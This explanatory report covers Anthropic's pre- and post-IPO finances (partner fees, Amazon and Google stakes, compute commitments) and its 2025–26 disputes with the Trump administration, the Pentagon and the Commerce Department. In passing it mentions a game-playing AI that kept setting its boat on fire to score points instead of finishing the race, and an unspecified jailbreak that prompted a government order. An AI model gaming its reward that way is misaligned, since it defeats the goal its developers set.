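OpenAI's figure would be far too high for 2025. Anthropic sold about $2.16 billion through Amazon and Google that year and paid them about $351 million, or 16% of those sales. Subtracting those payments from revenue would have reduced Anthropic's total by less than 8%.

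By 2026, "billions" had become plausible. Fees to channel partners, a group that includes the cloud companies, rose by $2.7 billion in the first half compared with a year earlier. *Anthropic Spends $2.7 Billion On Channel Partners Ahead Of IPO* (Haranas, 2026) treated that increase as the total, but the difference is small because Anthropic's entire sales and marketing budget was $120 million a year earlier. Subtracting $2.7 billion would lower first-half revenue by about 17%. The same percentage would take about $11 billion off the $65 billion run-rate.

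That is probably the upper limit, since some of the fees may have gone to partners whose sales would not change under net accounting. If the cloud companies received nearly all of the fees, their cut had risen from 16 to about 35 cents on the dollar.

Comparing Anthropic's revenue with OpenAI's is fair only if both companies treat partners' fees the same way. OpenAI's objection implies that it records partner sales after the partner's cut. If so, ranking the companies by run-rate favours Anthropic, by an amount that depends on how much each sells through partners. Anthropic's reliance on partners seems to be falling. The cloud share was about 44% over the first nine months of 2026, which implies roughly 40% in the third quarter.

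### What Amazon and Google paid and what they promised

Amazon agreed in 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. By the end of 2025 it had put in $8 billion through convertible notes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Google has also been an investor since 2023, and later totals suggest it had paid about $3 billion by early 2026.

Amazon and Google both made much larger deals with Anthropic in April 2026. Amazon invested $5 billion and promised up to $20 billion more. Google invested $10 billion and promised up to $30 billion more, in a deal that Bloomberg was first to report. Together the deals were worth up to $65 billion, of which $15 billion was invested immediately.

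The remaining $50 billion depended on conditions. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, under the contracts filed with the prospectus, Google could tie its $30 billion to revenue targets, while Amazon's money depended on computing capacity. Anthropic blacked out the targets, so readers of the contracts, like readers of the April stories, can't judge how likely the company was to receive the money.

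The price of the April investments is also odd. Google and Amazon bought shares at a $350 billion valuation when other investors were offering to invest at $800 billion or more. This is partly because Amazon's $5 billion bought Series G stock, the class Anthropic had sold in its February round, at the price set two months earlier. Anthropic may also have accepted a low price in exchange for computing capacity, since it agreed to spend heavily on Amazon's cloud as part of the same deal. The $350 billion valuation was one term of a larger deal and is a poor guide to what Anthropic was worth in April.

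The second difficulty is that adding the April deals to the May round counts $15 billion twice, because cloud companies had already committed that much of the round. Amazon supplied $5 billion of the $15 billion, which reduced its April promise from $20 billion to $15 billion. The other $10 billion almost certainly came from Google, whose remaining promise had fallen from $30 billion to $20 billion by the time of the IPO.

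Google bought about $10 billion of stock in the private sale alongside the IPO, and this purchase also counted towards its April promise (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*).

| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Paid before April 2026 | $8 billion | About $3 billion |
| Paid under the April deals at once | $5 billion | $10 billion |
| Promised in April, with conditions | Up to $20 billion | Up to $30 billion |
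| Paid from that promise in the May round | $5 billion | $10 billion (inferred) |
| Paid from that promise at the IPO | None | About $10 billion |
| Still promised after the IPO | Up to $15 billion | Up to $10 billion |
| Total paid | $18 billion | About $33 billion |

Seven months after the April deals, Anthropic had received $40 billion of the possible $65 billion, so the promises have held up well so far. It was still premature in April to call the whole sum an investment.

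### Stakes and votes

After the IPO, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's outstanding stock and Google owned 13.4%, not counting the underwriters' extra shares. The two stakes were worth about $308 billion at the IPO price, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The companies had paid about $51 billion for them.

Bloomberg had calculated in October that Amazon's stake was only about 9%, using the fully diluted share count. Dividing Amazon's 1.94 billion shares by the roughly 18 billion diluted shares at the IPO gives about 11%, so the choice of share count explains most of the difference. Some of Amazon's notes also converted into shares when Anthropic went public.

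Amazon holds further notes that it has not converted. Converting them all would raise its stake from 14.6% to 23.6%. Its contract allows conversion only while its stake is at or below 12%, a limit Amazon chose not to waive for the IPO. The contract presumably measures the stake on a different share count, since 14.6% is already above 12%.

Amazon and Google hold Class N stock, which has the same economic rights as Anthropic's ordinary Class A shares but no votes except where the law requires them. A Class N share generally becomes a voting share when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Any influence the two companies have over Anthropic must come from other sources, such as their control over computing capacity and the conditions on their remaining money. Zinner points out that having such contractual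 rights does not show that a supplier has used them to apply pressure.

### Circular financing

In October 2025, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic was in talks with Google over a cloud deal worth tens of billions of dollars. Days later, the companies announced an agreement that gave Anthropic access to up to one million of Google's AI chips. By the time of its final prospectus, Anthropic had committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it used the capacity. Its commitments to all suppliers totaled roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure.

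Critics call such arrangements circular financing because the investors' money returns to them as payment for computing. Google invests in Anthropic, Anthropic pays Google for chips, and Google records the payments as cloud revenue. Anthropic's rising valuation also adds to Google's profits because Google owns part of the company. If the investors' money were the only money involved, these figures would not be evidence of outside demand for the product.

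The usual reply is that outside customers pay for the computing. The size of the contracts supports this, at least arithmetically. Google's $33 billion would cover about 27% of what Anthropic has committed to pay it, and Amazon's $18 billion about 16%. Even if both companies paid the full amounts, Anthropic would need to find around two-thirds of the money elsewhere. Dina (2026) also stressed in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that the money would have to come from end customers.

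Anthropic's accounts support the critics more for 2025 than for 2026. In 2025, the company spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure but earned less than $4.6 billion, so investors had to cover part of the cost. In the first nine months of 2026, it earned about $33.3 billion and spent $18.8 billion on computing. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used. At the end of June, Anthropic held cash and short-term investments equal to 93% of all the money it had raised.

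Some of this revenue may still come from Anthropic's own investors. Anthropic describes its cloud partners as customers as well as investors and distributors, but the published totals do not separate what those companies bought for their own use from what they resold.

Anthropic's arrangement with the chipmaker Broadcom is more plainly circular, because Broadcom in effect lends Anthropic the money to pay Broadcom. Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of rent, at 9% annual interest in normal conditions. Anthropic cannot draw the money as cash. Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock in the private sale and agreed to absorb losses on a separate $63 billion chip-leasing deal if Anthropic defaults.

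Computing costs rose from 48% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 to 58% in the third. Anthropic blamed $5 billion of computing bought on short-term contracts, which cost much more than its long-term ones. It expects to replace that computing with cheaper capacity.

About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments falls due in the 12 months after September 30, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue. The company also has to pay its staff and its partners' fees, so its sales must keep growing to cover all these costs. If they don't, it can draw on its reserves, including about $117 billion from the IPO and the private sale. Five of the seven buyers in the private sale already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity.

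## The dispute with the Trump administration over AI policy

In July 2025, the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year, $200 million agreement to develop prototypes for national security. The company's public quarrel with the administration began that October. Eight months after the award, the department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

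### Sacks's charge and Anthropic's replies

On October 13, 2025, Jack Clark, then Anthropic's head of policy, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley. Clark (2025) compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds clothes on a chair, but Clark argued that people who turn on the light today find real creatures, which are AI systems that nobody fully understands.

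Clark called himself an optimist about the technology's progress but also "deeply afraid", partly because AI systems can pursue the wrong goal. He recalled a game-playing program that he and Amodei had written about in 2016, which kept setting its boat on fire to collect points instead of finishing the race. He was also afraid because AI had begun to write parts of its own successors. The measures he proposed were milder than his language. He wanted the public to force AI companies to publish data on jobs, mental health and misbehaving systems. He also said that a public crisis lets politicians justify more ambitious measures, which a suspicious reader could take as a plan to exploit fear.

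David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, replied on X the next day. Pietsch (2025) reported the post briefly for Bloomberg News in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem." Bloomberg's headline attributes the accusation only in its last word, "Sacks", which follows a colon. Bloomberg's opinion columns use the same format with the columnist's name, so a hurried reader could mistake the quoted accusation for a columnist's own view.

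Sacks's objections went beyond one essay. Axios' *New AI battle* reports that the White House had supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, arguing that 50 different sets of rules would cause chaos and slow innovation. Bove (2026) reported in *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’* that Sacks also thought fear of AI was itself a danger. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that Vice President JD Vance suggested in February 2025 that AI companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors. Its author discloses being engaged to an Anthropic employee.

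Bloomberg columnist Dave Lee phoned Clark for his October 15 column. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* quotes Clark's answers to Bloomberg at length. Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas. He said the company had backed California's SB 53, a law on transparency and whistleblower protection, only because Congress had not acted. He compared its disclosures to labels on food and medicine, and argued that openness now could prevent a restrictive reaction like the one the nuclear industry met.

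Amodei replied on October 21 in a statement that Anthropic published. He said the company had praised Trump's AI Action Plan, supported expanding energy production and objected to "a single proposed amendment", the moratorium. He also argued that it would make no sense for Anthropic to harm startups, because tens of thousands of them were its customers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025) covered the statement that day and put his claims of agreement with the administration near the top.

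The argument about customers is weaker than it looks. Most startups that buy Claude are not trying to build a rival to it, so a rule could hurt startups building rivals without hurting these customers.

### Was it regulatory capture?

Economists usually speak of regulatory capture when an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to police. Sacks meant a related tactic, in which a company shapes rules to suit itself, for instance by making them expensive for rivals. His charge combines three claims:

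1. Anthropic promotes AI rules.
2. Those rules would burden smaller rivals more than Anthropic.
3. Anthropic warns about AI in order to win support for those rules.

Anthropic plainly promotes AI regulation. According to The Decoder, Bloomberg noted that it was the only major AI company to publicly support SB 53, and it opposed the moratorium that would have blocked such laws. The charge that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for the states' activity is much harder to defend. The Senate rejected the moratorium 99 to 1, so the company's position was not unusual. Amodei also said that Anthropic would prefer one federal standard to a patchwork of state laws. That answers the complaint about the states, although a federal standard could favor large companies too.

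The effect on smaller rivals depends on how a rule is written. Compliance often has a fixed cost, which weighs more on a small company. If a law cost every developer $10 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 2% of it on compliance. Anthropic, with the $7 billion run-rate Amodei cited in October 2025, would spend about 0.14%. But SB 53, which applies to Anthropic, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Amodei said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Sacks's claim about this law therefore fails for startups and retains some force only for mid-sized developers just above the threshold.

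In August 2026, Sacks renewed his charge and warned that "a DMV for AI" would leave models waiting in long queues for approval, as Kahn (2026) recounted in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* A delay of several months could ruin a small developer but not a large one. SB 53 requires companies to publish their safety protocols and creates no such queue. Sacks was responding to a post on X in which Amodei said that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down leading companies and help smaller ones, through thresholds based on revenue, training costs or a model's capability. A rule for the most capable models would still cover a small company that built one, unless the rule also exempted companies with low revenue.

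Kahn agreed with Amodei on the general point. He conceded that large restaurant chains find food-safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, but noted that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. His example shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but it is weaker evidence for frontier AI, where the cost of computing already keeps most companies out.

The claim about motive is the hardest to test. Clark and Amodei wrote their post on the burning boat in 2016, about four years before Anthropic was founded, so they did not invent their worries to sell Claude. Albergotti (2025) judged in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that the two men weren't "faking it". On the other side, the investor Gavin Baker said in August 2026 that people he trusted had told him Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be the world's only private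 company. Baker did not name them, and an Anthropic spokeswoman called the claim "complete and utter nonsense".

A company's leaders can sincerely fear AI and still benefit commercially if their warnings attract safety-minded researchers, reassure cautious customers and make the product sound powerful. Albergotti also quoted the commentator Liron Shapira, who accepted that Anthropic's employees were genuinely worried but thought the company still benefited from presenting safety as a solvable problem. Benefit alone therefore cannot establish the motive that Sacks alleged. Better evidence would be a case in which Anthropic's stated principles conflicted with its interests.

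Anthropic's isolation also counts against a successful capture strategy, because companies that succeed at capture usually have allies in government. *Anthropic is isolated in every AI fight, and winning anyway* (Constantin, 2026) described the company as the odd one out in nearly every AI policy dispute. Kirsten Martin, a dean at Carnegie Mellon University, gave one explanation in *Anthropic draws fire from White House with AI warnings*: when one major company accepts regulation, the others look selfish. This isolation does not rule out an attempt at capture.

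### Amodei on chip sales to China

Amodei criticized Trump's policy on AI chip exports in an interview with Bloomberg's editor-in-chief, John Micklethwait, at the World Economic Forum in Davos on January 20, 2026. Weeks earlier, Trump had allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 AI chips to Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Amodei called the decision "crazy" and said, "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea," according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

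He argued that the United States was many years ahead of China in making chips and would be giving that lead away. The same day, Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI’s Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026) reported that the head of Google DeepMind said Chinese AI was only months behind. Both could be right, and if Chinese developers are that close with much worse chips, better chips might be most of what they need to catch up. The nuclear comparison is still loose, because the same chips also run ordinary commercial software.

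Anthropic's interests were mixed. Limits on chip sales hold back Chinese developers that compete with it, but eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026) noted that Nvidia and Microsoft had announced plans in November to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic. Amodei was therefore criticizing an investor's chip sales.

### The Pentagon's demand

That same month, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until February 27 to accept the new language, and Anthropic refused on February 26. These details come from the later appeals court opinion, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes.

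On the morning of the meeting, the opinion column *Anthropic Should Stand Its Ground Against the Pentagon* (Lee, 2026) urged the company to hold firm.

Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude, and within hours OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon. On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, a label the Pentagon normally uses for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Three days later, the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

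The Pentagon's main argument was about reliability in combat. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could alter Claude's guardrails. He also cited an incident in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad, which made him worry that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested the incident was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch". It also argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

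This episode is better evidence of Anthropic's sincerity than any of the statements from October. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Its revenue kept rising, though perhaps by less than it otherwise would have. A company that cared about safety only as a sales tactic would have had a strong reason to give way. But the refusal concerned how the military could use Claude, so it has little bearing on why Anthropic wanted rules for AI developers.

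Sacks stepped down as AI czar during the dispute. He announced the move on Bloomberg Television on March 26 and said he would co-chair the president's council of science and technology advisers, Reuters reported. He had used up the 130 days allowed to a special government employee, according to QOSHE's *David Sacks says he's no longer White House AI, crypto czar*. He had left the post by the time the administration next acted against Anthropic.

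Relations briefly improved when Amodei attended a White House meeting on April 17 that the administration called "productive and constructive", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). White House officials wanted wider access to Mythos, Anthropic's new and most powerful model, which was good at finding security flaws in software. At the time, the Pentagon was removing Claude, which it considered a risk, from its systems.

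### The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to block all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using two newly released models. Mythos 5 was available only to vetted organizations, while Fable 5 was a public version with extra safeguards. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to ensure it complied. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) relied on the company's statement and a US official who confirmed the letter.

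Bloomberg published the letter itself on June 16, which allowed outsiders to examine the government's legal reasoning. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found several weaknesses. Commerce had cited a regulation on military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but applied the order to foreigners from every country. The letter also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

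The central legal question was whether using an AI model counts as exporting it. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's country. But a Fable 5 user sends a prompt and receives an answer, and never gets the model's source code or its weights, the numbers that make it work. Regulators had already treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

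Commerce's best reply would involve distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic itself had warned that Chinese companies were doing this. The essay countered that the rules exclude compiled software from deemed exports, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. By analogy, the mere possibility of copying a model through its answers would not make every answer an export.

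Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) also called the use of export law unprecedented. Both analyses were about the government's authority, but a legally doubtful order can still respond to a real danger.

The danger that prompted this one was a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Amazon had alerted the government to it, according to Masnick (2026) on the technology site Techdirt. Amazon's report is surprising because the company was one of Anthropic's largest investors. The report does not establish that Amazon wanted the models shut down, and Amazon also stood to lose from a shutdown because it resells Claude. But it shows that an investor without ordinary voting rights can still greatly affect Anthropic.

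Trump softened his position within a week. After meeting Amodei at the G7 summit, he said that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly", as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump says he no longer views Anthropic as a national security threat*. The administration withdrew the restrictions on June 30, ending what CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions* called a weekslong dispute. A lawsuit against the order had been filed only seven days earlier, too recently for a court to have settled whether the government had the power it claimed.

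Personal relations had made the conflict worse. Kahn (2026) wrote in *Anthropic has bucked the rules of Trump's Washington. It's cost them* that the company had not hired a "Trump whisperer". Curi (2026) reported in *Lutnick* that co-founder Tom Brown helped repair the relationship through talks with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the national cyber director. On September 1, Lutnick said, "We trust Anthropic," and added that the company had done what the administration asked. This implies that Anthropic made concessions, but Lutnick did not specify them.

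### Two court rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and the company had to challenge them in separate courts.

| | San Francisco case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | District court, Judge Rita Lin | D.C. Circuit, a panel of three appeals judges |
| Law | Section 3252, with a narrow definition of supply-chain risk | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, with a broader one |
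| Ruling | August 27: struck down the designation | September 25: upheld the designation, 2–1 |
| Finding on free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism | The government acted on Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Next step | News outlets expected the government to fight the ruling | Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case |

The rulings conflict less than the headlines suggest, since the Washington majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and under that reading its good intentions made no difference. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that words such as "sabotage" elsewhere in the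 definition limit it to deceptive, hostile acts, and that the majority's reading would let the Pentagon threaten any supplier that refused its terms. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) likewise argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words supported a different reading.

The courts disagreed about why the government acted. Lin found that officials wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for its "arrogance", according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). In the appeals judges' view, the Pentagon chose to do without a supplier that refused a contract term it wanted. The courts may have differed partly because they reviewed different measures. Lin also blocked Trump's ban across the whole government and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business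 with Anthropic. Those measures went far beyond protecting Pentagon systems, so punishment is a more plausible motive for them than for excluding Claude alone.

Anthropic argues in its petition that the Washington ruling exposes other US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, Law360 reported in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On November 20, with the petition still undecided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would take the case, noting that the court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude was thus still in force more than two months after Lutnick said the administration trusted Anthropic.
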